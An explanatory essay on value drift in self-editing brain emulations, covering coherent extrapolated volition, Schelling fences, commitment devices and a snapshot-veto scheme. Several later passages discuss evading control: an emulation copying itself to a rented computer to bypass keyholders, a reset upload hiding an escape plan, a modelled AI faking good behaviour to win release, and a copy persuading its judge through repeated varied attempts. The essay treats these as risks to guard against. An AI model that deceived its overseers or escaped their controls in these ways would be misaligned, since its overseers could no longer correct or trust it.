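A toy example shows how much the order of arguments could matter. Suppose the caseworker rates how much a stranger's trouble should count, from 0 for not at all to 100 for as much as a friend's, and starts at 50. She will hear six arguments, which conclude that the right rating is 5, 20, 35, 65, 80 and 95. An argument convinces her only if its conclusion is within 20 points of her present view, and she then adopts that conclusion. At 50, only the arguments for 35 and 65 can convince her, and once she accepts one, the other can no longer do so. If she accepts 65 first, she can go on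 to 80 and 95, and if she accepts 35 first, she can go on to 20 and 5.

So two copies of her could hear the same six arguments in different orders, accept only the ones they found convincing, and end at 95 and 5. Hearing the arguments again wouldn't bring either copy to the other's view. Real people aren't this rigid, and she could reduce the problem by hearing all six before changing her mind. But a mind that plans to reflect for centuries can't hear every argument before it changes any of its views.

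The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests that two people who reach different conclusions should trace their reasoning back to the point where it diverged and ask who made the better decision there. Emulations could do this literally by running snapshots of themselves from that point, but they would still be judging the decision by values that resulted from it.

### What Fred would want if he knew more

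A mind's idealised values are those it would hold if it knew more and reflected better. They offer a standard for judging a change without siding with the earlier or later self, since both might differ from the ideal. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes making humanity's idealised values the goal of a very powerful AI. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

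Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a clear sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred plans to murder Steve and says he must do it because Steve hurts people. But Fred actually hates Steve, even though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder isn't part of what Fred really wants. He suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would find Fred's regret after losing his hatred as easy to understand as his regret after opening the wrong box.

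Such modification might be routine for an emulation. But Fred could also edit out his horror of murder, and then he would kill Steve without regret. We should consult the Fred without hatred because Fred already wanted to be rid of it. The caseworker also wanted to be rid of something, though, and her wish to be a less distracted worker led her astray. A person's idea of who she would like to be may be as mistaken as her other judgements.

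Yudkowsky names several ways the exercise can become unreliable. "Spread" means that the person's future wishes are hard to predict, "muddle" that they contradict each other, and "distance" that they would be hard to explain to the present person, or even incomprehensible to her if the distance is great. He would accept warnings from very distant selves much more readily than recommendations. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant descendants would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he wouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but he would stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

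This rule would suit a self-editing emulation, which could let a future self it barely understood talk it out of an edit but require a much better case to be talked into one. The rule wouldn't prevent the slaveholder's moral growth either, because his later self is warning him to stop doing something.

However, the proposal is circular. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* restates it with idealised people who know themselves perfectly and have more self-control or a greater ability to modify themselves. If the ideal judge is a mind that has edited itself, we would need to know that its edits were growth before relying on its verdict.

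### Seven Armstrongs

*Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (Armstrong 2013) imagines Armstrong's own values going wrong under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The first Armstrong wants to be more altruistic. Later versions care equally about all sentient creatures, then all living things (because the line between the two is unclear), then everything worthwhile, and then everything. The seventh values every object and dislikes seeing any destroyed, yet he is ready to start destroying things himself.

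Readers of the post disagreed about which step was the mistake. One blamed the first, because "more altruistic" is too vague a wish to preserve anybody's values. Another objected to equal concern for all sentient creatures, which he thought impossible. A third blamed only the last step, since the others had reasons behind them. Yudkowsky imagined a scene in which he shows an AI the sequence as an example of what not to do, and the AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. Another reader continued the scene by asking the AI to make him clever enough to answer, and the AI agreed and asked him for a rule about which upgrades were safe.

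One suggestion was to let the first Armstrong argue with the seventh, and to accept the change if the seventh persuaded him. This improves on simply asking the earlier self, because the evidence that changed the slaveholder might persuade his younger self too, while Gandhi at zero could say nothing to persuade Gandhi at 100. But a reader asked how anyone would rule out hypnosis or clever manipulation, and a later self that thinks a thousand times faster would be very good at both.

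Another reader proposed refusing the first step if any of its foreseeable consequences looked objectionable now. He saw that this rule would keep a racist from ever giving up racism, so he suggested letting values move only two or three steps from the present ones, with the option of changing that limit later. This is close to Gandhi's five-point rule, and the limit could gradually shift in the same way.

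A conclusion also isn't necessarily wrong because the first Armstrong would find it absurd. One reader imagined an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because women would be next. He correctly predicts what would follow, and his only mistake is thinking it would be bad. Armstrong's ending is much harder to defend, but the reader argued that the faults lie in the reasoning at each step and that people should look for them there.

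Armstrong also thought that if ten trillion different moral starting points led to only a thousand end points, that would show the process was flawed, because the outcome would depend more on the process than on anybody's values. A reader replied that any process of improvement might have far fewer good end points than starting points. Agreement among copies of one person can't settle this, and a test with very different people might not either. If even the slaveholder and the recruit arrived at the same values, the process might have forced them together, or they might both have found out what is right.

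### Which ideal self?

The circle and the effects of order are also problems for people who use idealised values as a theory of ethics rather than as a goal for an AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines idealising subjectivism, the view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This view had been something like his best guess about ethics. It seems to offer a standard for correcting a person's values without relying on moral facts that are independent of everyone's attitudes.

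One of his worries is that the view gives no single answer. People can be idealised by giving them more facts, time or intelligence, or better company, in many combinations and orders, and the results may differ. *CEV*, an online critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, similarly argues that human intuitions about value are a collection of accidents, so a small difference in which ones a procedure emphasises could change the result drastically. A person could not settle which procedure to use by asking what her idealised self would choose, because she would already need a procedure to find that out.

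Carlsmith also worries that the view makes people passive, because someone who wants only to do what her ideal self would approve treats her own values as facts to look up. He still gives idealisation a role, since people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value and can choose how much authority to give imagined versions of themselves. But he thinks they can't aim forever at the self they would become, and at some point have to decide who to be.

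An emulation could consult its possible selves much more thoroughly than a person can. It could run ten copies for a year, each on a different path of reflection, and compare their conclusions. If they agreed, it would have learned something about its values. If they didn't, Carlsmith's argument implies that there may be no further fact about its idealised values to settle the disagreement, and it would have to choose. "Growth" would then partly mean whatever change the emulation had decided to count as growth. An outside judge might detect deception or pressure, but couldn't always say which of the paths free of both was the right one.

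### A pill that makes Gandhi cleverer

The philosopher Nick Land imagines offering Gandhi a different pill, which would vastly increase his intelligence but might also change his values, even radically. Nobody can predict the changes, because only someone who has taken the pill could think them through. Land thinks there is nothing we trust above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing, and that refusing the pill to protect one's present values is self-defeating. If Gandhi has good reasons for his values, they ought to survive better thinking, and he has less reason to protect any that wouldn't.

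Supporters also argue from history that curiosity and the complexity of morality seem to grow with intelligence, from mosquito to rat to chimpanzee to human. Nobody would want to live by the moral code of a less intelligent species. Our distant ancestors couldn't have understood or approved of our values, and we are glad they didn't refuse to become us.

But we are glad because we judge by our own values, as any later self would. The line-up is also a short list of evolved animals, ranked by one of them, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to an edited mind. A cleverer recruit might be a more effective killer. Many AI researchers hold that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goals. If they are right, the pill could improve Gandhi's reasoning and separately make his values worse.

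Land also gives Gandhi only two options, to accept or refuse. But Gandhi could look for ways of becoming more intelligent that disturb his values less, or spend time working out what it would mean to preserve them. He could also wait, because refusing today leaves him free to accept tomorrow, while if he accepts, he may never want to go back. This seems a strong reason to refuse at first, and it is stronger for an emulation, which needn't grow old while it thinks.

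An emulation could also give the pill to a copy, but the original might not understand the copy's report. Small doses would help, since each version could explain itself to the one before. These doses would be like Alexander's series of pills, but with less accurate labels. The protection would come from making each version explain itself to the first one as well. By Yudkowsky's measure of distance, the emulation should slow down when the first version can no longer follow the explanations.

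### Learning to value something

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who try to acquire a value they can only partly appreciate, such as someone who takes a class to learn to love classical music. The student can't yet enjoy the music for the reasons an expert does. She acts on provisional reasons, which Callard calls proleptic, and knows they are a poor substitute for the ones she hopes to have. She judges her progress by the standards of the listener she is trying to become.

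This explains how the slaveholder could have had a part in his own improvement without approving of abolition at the start. It would be enough that he felt something was wrong and tried to understand it. Gandhi accepts losing his pacifism in exchange for the money. He isn't trying to learn what is good about killing, and would think there was nothing to learn. The caseworker wanted fewer interruptions, and she wasn't trying to learn to care less either.

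A change that somebody works towards for its own sake is therefore more likely to be growth than one that comes as a side effect, but this is far from conclusive. The recruit may aspire to courage and brotherhood and work hard at both, and the convert may have tried for years to see the world differently.

How someone acquires the value also matters. The music student spends months listening, and she can find out that the music bores her or that she only wanted to impress a friend. An edit that made her love it overnight would give her no chance to find out. If the caseworker wanted to stay calm around suffering people, she could learn to by spending time with them, as nurses do. This would take much longer than the third edit, but she would still be reading the letters while she learned and could notice if the calm was making her worse at answering them.

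## Can a fixed line stop the slide?

Even with a full record of an emulation's edits, it is hard to tell corruption from growth. A simpler approach is to choose a line in advance and refuse to cross it, however harmless the next step looks. Alexander recommends this to Gandhi, and people do the same with drink, cigarettes and late nights. The evidence suggests that such lines help some people and work best when somebody else helps enforce them.

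### A line that stands out

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the stranger to think of it too, though it wasn't especially convenient. An answer like this is called a Schelling point, or focal point.

A Schelling fence is a conspicuous line that a person commits in advance never to cross, so that small steps cannot add up. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the people who need to agree on the line may be one person at different times. Gandhi with 100% of his original reluctance to murder can't stay and argue with the Gandhi who has 95%, so he needs a limit that both will recognise.

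On a smooth slope, any argument for stopping at 95 works almost as well for stopping at 94. Taking no pills is a natural stopping point, but it would cost Gandhi $5 million that he could have given to charity. Alexander has him make 95 stand out by swearing an oath to take only five pills. He must swear it before the first pill, because a later Gandhi would choose a stopping point below 95.

If Gandhi doesn't trust his own virtue, he can give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth pill. The Gandhi at 95 expects to take five more pills and earn $5 million, so losing the possessions has to seem worse to him than giving up that money. Once the friend has destroyed everything, the threat no longer gives Gandhi a reason to refuse the seventh pill, so the friend would do better to destroy something for each extra pill.

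Another of Alexander's examples shows what can happen without a fixed line. In an imaginary country, 49 per cent of people are atheists who hate religion, and 51 small religions have 1 per cent each. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they help the atheists ban them, then do the same with the Sikhs and the Jains. That leaves the religions with 48 per cent, so the atheists can now ban the Zoroastrians too. The believers should have agreed at the start to defend every religion, including the ones they disliked.

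Something similar could happen inside one mind. Boredom used to make the caseworker ask whether her job was worth doing. When she reduced her boredom, she lost a motive that might have counted against her third edit.

A line can have exceptions if everyone knows where they end. Alexander points out that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years, and he thinks tradition has made that exception to free speech a Schelling point too.

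### One more turn

Alexander also describes playing the computer game Civilization one evening and wanting to be in bed by midnight. At midnight he decides that ten more minutes can't matter. At 12:10 he decides the same thing, and he is still playing at sunrise. The next ten minutes of play look more attractive when they are about to begin, even though no pill has changed his values.

Psychologists explain this by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. The usual formula is

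V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k is a number that shows how impatient the person is, and V is what the reward is worth to her now. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the example of someone choosing between $500 and $1,000 a year later. They set k at 0.003 per day.

| Choice | What the $500 is worth now | What the $1,000 is worth now | She prefers |
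|---|---|---|---|
| $500 today or $1,000 in one year | $500 | $477 | $500 |
| $500 in one year or $1,000 in two | $239 | $313 | $1,000 |
| $500 in two years or $1,000 in three | $157 | $233 | $1,000 |
| All three together | $895 | $1,024 | the three $1,000s |

She wants to be patient next year and impatient today. With these numbers, she changes her mind when the $500 is about a month away. The agents in Everitt's model never do this, because they discount by the same factor at every step, so their preference between two rewards doesn't change as the rewards get closer.

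Alexander's remedy is to commit early in the evening, while he still prefers sleep, to stop playing at midnight. When midnight comes, he compares stopping with giving up his only credible limit and probably playing all night, and that scares him into switching off the computer. If he compared midnight only with 12:10, he would always choose 12:10. Midnight works well as a limit because it is a round number. If he thought of the problem at 12:01, he would find it easier to commit to stopping after the current turn than at 12:10.

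### Making one lapse count for all of them

The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a general theory of willpower on this idea. He argues that people don't know what they will do in future, and their best evidence is what they did last time. Someone who smokes today has reason to expect that she will smoke tomorrow. If she sees today's cigarette as a precedent, she is choosing between smoking and abstaining over a whole series of days, and she can prefer to abstain over the series even when she would choose to smoke if only today counted. In the table, the impatient woman prefers to wait once she considers all three choices together.

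Kirby and Guastello (2001) tested this with people who preferred a smaller sum today to a larger one in six days, but would wait for the larger sum when both were ten days further off. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) describes the results. When participants heard that they would face the same choice five times, ten days apart, and could choose differently each time, 33 per cent switched to the larger, later sum. When the experimenters suggested that the first choice was the best guide to the others, 46 per cent switched, though the sample was too small for that difference to be significant. When participants had to choose once for the whole series, 84 per cent switched.

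Only the first two results concern willpower, because people in the last group couldn't reverse their decision. The gap suggests that many people want to be patient but don't trust themselves to be, which is a reason to prefer a lock over a resolution.

Other experiments mostly agree. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four experiments on bundling choices together, three of which made people more patient. Stein and Madden tested 252 people online with hypothetical money, keeping the total the same regardless of the number of payments. Participants accepted longer waits when one choice settled three payments, and longer still when it settled nine. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* (Stein, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found a stronger effect for losses in 302 cigarette smokers. This is mildly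 encouraging because an emulation's first version would count drift as a loss.

But thinking about future choices can also make people give in. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, offered 80 students a free film rental and a choice between worthy films and silly ones. Among those who thought it was a single choice, 57.5 per cent took a silly film, compared with 80 per cent of those who expected to choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar attribute the difference to the second group feeling less guilty, because they believed they would choose something better next time. In a separate experiment, people were too optimistic about their later choices.

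So a person has to know that more choices are coming and also believe that giving in now makes giving in later more likely. Alexander's first Gandhi doesn't believe the second part, since he expects to stop at 95 whatever he does today. The caseworker could make the same mistake by telling herself she will be stricter about the next edit.

### What a lapse reveals

Ainslie says little about why one lapse should lead to another. The economists Bénabou and Tirole suggest that people don't know how strong their willpower is. They feel the strength of a craving at the time but can't remember it accurately, so later they judge themselves by what they did.

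Suppose that resisting a craving costs a woman 3 points of discomfort and brings her 5 points of benefit later. If her will is strong, the discomfort feels like 4 points at the moment of temptation, and she resists. If it is weak, the discomfort feels like 5.5 and she gives in. Now suppose that a remembered lapse would convince her that she was weak, so that tomorrow she wouldn't even try, which would cost her another point. Resisting now brings 6 points in all, and even the weak-willed woman holds out. But if there is only a 40 per cent chance that she will remember the lapse, the threat is worth only 0.4 and she gives in. (The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows the model.)

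The best rule in the model is often a flexible one that allows exceptions on very bad days. It works only if she can later tell a real excuse from an invented one. If she can't, she may need a fixed rule with no exceptions, which she then has to keep even on days when an exception would be sensible.

Rules can also do harm, and an emulation could keep a harmful one for centuries. Someone with little faith in himself may treat every small decision as a test of character and keep denying himself things long after this has stopped helping him. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain misers, workaholics and people with anorexia. In the worst case, the rule does only harm, because the strong-willed person overdoes it to prove that he isn't weak and the weak-willed person gives in anyway.

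An emulation that logged every edit couldn't forget its lapses, and if it also recorded the circumstances, it could check its excuses. It might then manage with a flexible rule where a person would need a fixed line. But if it could read its own self-control settings, it wouldn't need to judge its willpower by its behaviour. It would learn nothing new from a lapse, so the fear of learning something bad about itself would no longer hold it back, and its rules could stop working.

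### What happens to people who commit themselves

Total abstinence is the clearest line, but it leaves a person with no fallback after the first lapse. Bénabou and Tirole cite psychologists who think "Just Say No" campaigns against drugs often backfire, because one small slip makes people lose faith in themselves and give up. But public health researchers have found that even a failed attempt to quit smoking makes a person more likely to quit eventually.

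Some people also favor moderation. In supermarket data, the less healthy version of a product tends to come in smaller packages at a higher price per unit, possibly because shoppers ration themselves by keeping less at home. But none of this evidence compares a ban with a ration for the same people facing the same temptation.

The most useful evidence about lines that carry a penalty for crossing them comes from smokers in the Philippines. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank that offered a contract to randomly chosen smokers. A smoker who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got her money back without interest, and if she failed, the bank gave it to charity. Collectors made weekly visits to most of those who signed to take deposits. The average client put in 550 pesos,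 or about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

Only 11 per cent of the smokers who received the offer signed. Six months after the contracts ended, the researchers gave everyone a surprise test with no money at stake. Smokers who had received the offer, including those who turned it down, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. Between 8.9 and 14.7 per cent of the control group had quit, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test. The offer raised the number who quit by about a third.

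But 66 per cent of the people who signed failed the first test, even though they had wanted a line, chosen it in advance and put their own money behind it. Those who failed had deposited less than those who succeeded, so the people who most needed a penalty faced a smaller one. Some of them had cut down without stopping, which counted as failure under the contract.

J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network on poverty, adds that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money rather than the collectors' visits. Two of the three researchers had ties to stickK.com, a company that offers similar contracts online.

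Only one smoker in nine accepted a free contract to quit, though many smokers say they want to, so few emulations may volunteer for a lock on their own minds. People sometimes accept limits more readily. Giné and colleagues cite an experiment in which 37 of 51 business students set themselves binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, but the students didn't always choose the best dates.

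### Locks on self-editing

With no emulations to test, anything about how they would use such lines is inference from people who couldn't edit their own minds.

An emulation might ban edits to certain circuits. If the caseworker had banned changes to her response to other people's distress, the ban would have stopped her third edit. It would still have allowed her to reduce her boredom, which made her lose her friends and led to the third edit. If tsvibt is right that a human value is spread across the whole mind, no list of protected circuits will be complete. A ban on all editing would be easier to define and defend, but it would also rule out her improvement in concentration, which seems to have done no harm by itself, and any edit that worked as a medical treatment.

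She could limit the number of edits instead. A count is easy to check, and five edits a year would have given her more time to see what the first one had done. But a limit on the count doesn't limit the size of each edit. She could pack ten changes into one edit, or use all five to weaken the same value.

A waiting period would counter hyperbolic discounting. The woman in Stein and Madden's example makes the patient choice when the tempting option is more than about a month away. A rule that every edit must wait two months would therefore help an emulation that wanted to edit itself to quickly escape a bad afternoon. It wouldn't help the Gandhi at 95, who would still want the sixth pill after two months.

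A waiting period also has to specify whose time it uses. At a thousand times human speed, a month for the caseworker is about 44 minutes for her human friends, who could hardly object in time. Waiting a week of their time would take her about 19 years of her own. An emulation could avoid this by slowing itself to human speed whenever it wanted to edit, but it would lose its job to one that didn't slow down.

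Finally, the computer that runs her could refuse to apply any edit without the approval of, for example, two of three people her first version chose. This is like Gandhi's arrangement with his friend, except that these people can prevent the edit rather than only punish it.

### When the resolve is also a setting

All these rules have the same weakness if the emulation enforces them itself. Gandhi's pills lower only his reluctance to kill, so he still cares about keeping his oath and his possessions however many he takes. But an emulation's edits could change how much it cares about either.

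Guilt is one example. Khan and Dhar think that people resist temptation largely to avoid feeling guilty. If the caseworker has promised herself never to edit her sympathy, but guilt about unanswered appeals is making her miserable, she could reduce the guilt without breaking her promise. The next day, the promise would be much easier to break. An emulation that wants to keep a line should therefore first protect whatever makes it keep lines, including guilt, memory of past lapses and respect for promises. If nobody understands the brain well, the emulation won't know where all of these are.

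How well a line survives depends on what holds it in place.

| What enforces the line | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Her own resolve | an edit that weakens resolve or guilt |
| Fear of losing faith in herself | the same edits, or being able to read her own settings |
| Property that a friend will destroy | an edit that makes her stop wanting the property |
| Keys that other people hold | deceiving or persuading them, or running herself on a computer without the lock |

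Only the keys would still work if everything she wanted changed, because they depend on the keyholders and not on her wishes. The keyholders have to be harder to fool than she is, which would become more difficult if the edits they approved made her cleverer. They also shouldn't profit from her edits, which rules out her employer. An unmodified copy of her could hold a key and think at her speed, but copies have their own problems. Someone also has to control the hardware. Omohundro expected an AI to look for ways around prohibitions, and an emulation that could copy itself to a rented computer would have an easy way around the keys.

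Locks may also weaken an emulation's self-control. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person forced to behave well learns nothing about her own willpower and may be less likely to attempt self-control once she is free. In the model, outside control helps people with very little confidence in themselves, harms those with a moderate amount and makes no difference to the most confident. So an emulation that had spent a century under a lock might edit itself recklessly once the lock came off. An emulation might do better to lock only the edits that would damage its ability to object, and practise restraint on the rest.

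### Drift behind the fence

A rule controls what a person does, but her wants can keep changing while she follows it. Suppose the caseworker promises to answer every private letter from a former applicant. After some years she may still answer every letter but no longer care about the people who write. Anyone who judged her by her replies would think her values had held. The rule would then have made her later self miserable without preserving what the first version cared about, and she might drop it as soon as nobody was checking.

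Some people reply that keeping a rule strengthens the value behind it, as practising generosity can make a person more generous. The smoking contract gives this a little support, since its effect lasted for six months after the bank had settled the accounts. But the smokers may have stayed off cigarettes because their cravings faded, without valuing their health more. If a mind already resents the rule, keeping it might weaken the value.

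The objection is weaker against a limit on editing than against a rule about conduct. A ban on editing sympathy removes one cause of drift, however the emulation feels about it. She could still change through ordinary experience, so the people around her would still need to watch what she does when helping others requires a sacrifice.

Having other people hold the keys could also make some drift easier to see. The caseworker would have to request every edit, and the keyholders would have a list of the requests they had refused. If she asked once in her first year to feel less distress, and was asking every week by her fifth, they would know something had changed, even though her settings were the same.

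## Could an unmodified copy hold a veto over its later versions?

A snapshot of the caseworker from before her first edit could hold a key to her settings. It would still want what she wanted then, so another keyholder could wake it whenever she asked for a further edit and let it refuse.

### How the veto would work

The scheme has five steps.

1. Before her first edit, the caseworker saves a snapshot and stores it where no later version of her can alter it.
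2. When she wants an edit, she copies her present self and applies the edit to the copy. The copy lives with it for a year or so and may ask for further edits, as she could.
3. The keyholders wake the snapshot, who acts as judge. She reads the copy's records, watches it work and asks it questions.
4. The judge approves the edit or refuses it. The keyholders let the present caseworker apply it only if the judge approves.
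5. The keyholders shut the judge down and keep only the stored file, so the next time they wake her she remembers nothing of the case.

The last step restores the judge each time so that her standard stays the same, because judging would itself change her. After a hundred afternoons with edited copies, she would find them much less strange than she did at first, even though nobody had edited her.

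### Why the judge has to be the original

The result depends heavily on which version judges. Take Alexander's Gandhi again, with his one-point pills and his five-point rule.

| Who holds the veto | What the judge sees | Where Gandhi ends |
|---|---|---|
| The version just before each pill | a Gandhi one point below him | 0 |
| The original, at 100 | a Gandhi one point further below him after each pill | 95 |
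| A snapshot that Gandhi replaces every five pills | a Gandhi one to five points below him | 0 |

Unlike keeping the original snapshot, replacing it every five pills lets Gandhi fall all the way to zero, even though no snapshot accepts a drop of more than five points. After five pills he saves a new snapshot at 95, which approves everything down to 90. The twentieth snapshot starts at 5 and approves zero.

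Replacing the judge on a timetable slows the drift. If Gandhi could save a new judge only once in ten years of his own time, he would lose at most five points a decade and need nearly two centuries to reach zero. That protects a mind running at human speed, but a mind running a thousand times faster would go through those two centuries in about ten weeks of calendar time.

The original must also compare himself with each new Gandhi. If the keyholders showed him only how the sixth pill changed the Gandhi at 95, he would see a drop of one point and might well allow it.

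Using the original as the judge also limits the harm from poor judgement. Suppose the judge can't detect a difference of less than eight points. The original would still refuse the eighth pill, because that pill would leave Gandhi at 92. If Gandhi instead replaced the judge with a copy of his current self before every pill, the judge would never notice a change, because each pill lowers him by only one point.

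### Workers who start again from the same morning

Snapshots could also prevent drift without anyone having to judge later versions. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of related emulations whose members would give up their lives for the group's shared aims. Such a group would choose one saved state, run copies of it through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect their software directly. Every copy begins with the same motives, so the tests show what any future copy will be like at the start. The copies then work for a short time and consent to deletion before their values can diverge, and fresh copies of the same state replace them.

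Shulman suggests that rival groups could police a treaty this way. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and regular resets would reassure a country that the inspectors weren't collecting information for an attack. (A dictator could staff a police force by the same method.)

Resetting copies avoids the problem of telling growth from corruption, because no copy lives long enough for either. But Shulman also expects these groups to improve their workers. They might try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, or alter the software to imitate drugs and surgery, then use the best performers as templates for the next generation. The original template would then be replaceable, like Gandhi's snapshot. Resets would stop drift within each generation, but each new template could move the values a little further from those of the first.

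Shulman writes that if competition were fierce enough, emulations might have to adopt changes that made them more productive at some risk to their sanity or values. Over time this could produce a population that earlier generations would have thought worthless. He hopes that carefully chosen early emulations would coordinate to prevent such a race before it changed them.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that resetting all emulations to one state would sacrifice too much innovation. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, which may be hard to merge into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. He also doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it, so finding and removing differences in values might be expensive. Contracts and property rights already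 let people with different values cooperate, and emulations could agree to the terms of their lives before they exist.

Shulman's resets restore the whole mind at once, so they don't depend on separating values from everything else. Hanson's doubt is a bigger problem for a veto, because a judge examining a copy that has lived with an edit for a year will find hundreds of differences from herself and must work out which ones matter.

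### One hour at a time

Contributors to an online forum imagined a more extreme version of resetting. They would find an ethical and brilliant scientist, a "Gandhi-Einstein", upload him, and run him at very high speed with the mission of taking over the world for everyone's good. They would reset him after every hour of his subjective time. He could leave information for the next version of himself, but only as a book or a library.

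Resetting the copy every hour seems frequent enough to be safe. One contributor argued that the values of a stable, thoughtful person in calm surroundings hardly change in an hour, and certainly change less than in a thousand years. But hourly resets limit how much work the copy can do. If he reads 300 words a minute and each version adds 500 words of notes, the notes reach 18,000 words after 36 resets, and the next version spends his whole hour reading. Longer periods, such as the week somebody suggested, would give him more time to work but also more time to change.

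He could keep the book short by summarising it, but drift could still happen despite the reset, because whoever writes the summary decides what all the later versions will believe about their work. Suppose reset copies of the caseworker leave each other advice. One writes that long letters rarely lead to funding, the next adds that it is best to skip them, and a later one, who has never read a long letter, advises against reading anything after the first page, even though each of them woke up as kind as the original. Someone other than the writers would have to check the notes against the original's standards, just as a judge checks edits.

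Another contributor worried that the scientist might come to hate being reset and hide a plan for escape in the book. Choosing someone willing to be reset makes this less likely, but the scheme needs every version to stay willing for its whole hour, through perhaps millions of hours.

### When the judge is out of her depth

A judge would have the most trouble with edits that make the caseworker more intelligent. If she can't follow the edited caseworker's reasoning, she has to rely on its behaviour. But it may know that she is watching, and if it likes its new values, it has a reason to behave the way she wants.

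*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates this problem with a fictional emulation, Emma, whose makers want to be sure that she shares their goals. Emma could behave well in the laboratory just to win her release, so the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped and watches what she does. A judge might have to deceive the edited caseworker similarly, or at least leave her unsure whether the trial was over.

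The judge could also refuse any change she didn't understand. That would be safe, but it would keep the caseworker close to her original ability while her competitors improved. Making the judge smarter wouldn't solve the problem, because the keyholders would then need someone to check what the enhancement had done to her.

A cleverer copy might persuade the judge to approve a bad edit, and resetting her makes this easier. She always starts from the same state, so she would give the same answer each time if the copy repeated an argument in exactly the same way. But the copy can vary its approach. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of convincing her, a hundred different attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The copy can also remember which arguments nearly worked and try them again on a judge who doesn't remember hearing them.

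The keyholders could reduce this risk by allowing one hearing per edit and keeping a log of earlier requests for her to read. They could also forbid the copy to speak to her, so that she judged only from records of its work. This would protect her from clever talk but also keep her from hearing good reasons for a change. For example, a slaveholder's younger self in her position would see that his successor had given away most of his property, but wouldn't learn why.

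### When the judge is out of date

After fifty years, the first caseworker wouldn't know what had happened to her job or her friends. She might refuse the edit because the copy no longer visited a friend she loved, unaware that the friend had died ten years earlier. She would need a briefing to judge fairly.

Suppose the judge needs one day of reading to catch up on each year she has missed. If the caseworker asks for an edit every month for fifty years, the judge will need an average of about 25 days of reading per request. Over 600 requests that comes to 41 years of reading, and she forgets all of it. The keyholders could save the briefed judge and use her next time, but then the judge would change too, and they would be back to replacing the snapshot.

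A long briefing may also change the judge's values before she reaches a verdict. She would spend weeks alone with a history of her own life that somebody had selected and written. If the present caseworker wrote it, the caseworker would probably explain each earlier edit as she now sees it. Records from the time would be better than a history written afterwards, and the keyholders could let the judge choose what to read. Even so, after reading fifty years of records, the judge might no longer be shocked by some of the changes, and she would have trouble telling whether she had come to understand them or just got used to them.

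### By what right?

Even if the first caseworker judged perfectly, the later one could ask why she should obey. Parfit (1984) gives a closely matching example in *Reasons and Persons*. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. In the passage that *Parfit and the Russians* quotes, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

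In middle age the husband does change his mind, and he asks his wife to release him. According to Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), she believes she made her promise to a man who no longer exists, so her husband can't release her from it.

If the two men are different people, though, it is unclear why the younger one should decide what happens to the older one's land. Parfit (1973) argued that past commitments bind a person less when the psychological connection between the earlier and later self is weaker. The caseworker may have agreed to the veto before her first edit, but on this view that agreement would bind her less the more she had changed. The veto would then have the least authority over the versions it was most meant to restrain. But a later version who says she isn't bound by the first caseworker's promises also has a weaker claim to the first caseworker's savings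 and name.

The wife also couldn't ask the young man what he would say now. If he were an emulation, the keyholders could wake his snapshot and let him argue with his older self. He might hold her to the promise, or he might learn something about the estates that made him release her. So a snapshot lets the earlier self reconsider, which an ordinary promise to the dead doesn't.

### Ulysses and Margo

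Doctors and lawyers face a practical version of this question. Some people with recurring mental illness make Ulysses contracts, in which they ask doctors, while they are well, to treat them in their next episode even if they refuse at the time. The name comes from Homer's story of Ulysses, who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed comments from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder. They found that 82 per cent supported such arrangements, and most supporters explained that illness distorts their thinking.

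Their support makes sense because the illness passes. Ulysses can thank his sailors once the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens, and a patient who has recovered can say whether the treatment was right. The caseworker won't recover from her edits, so nobody will get that confirmation.

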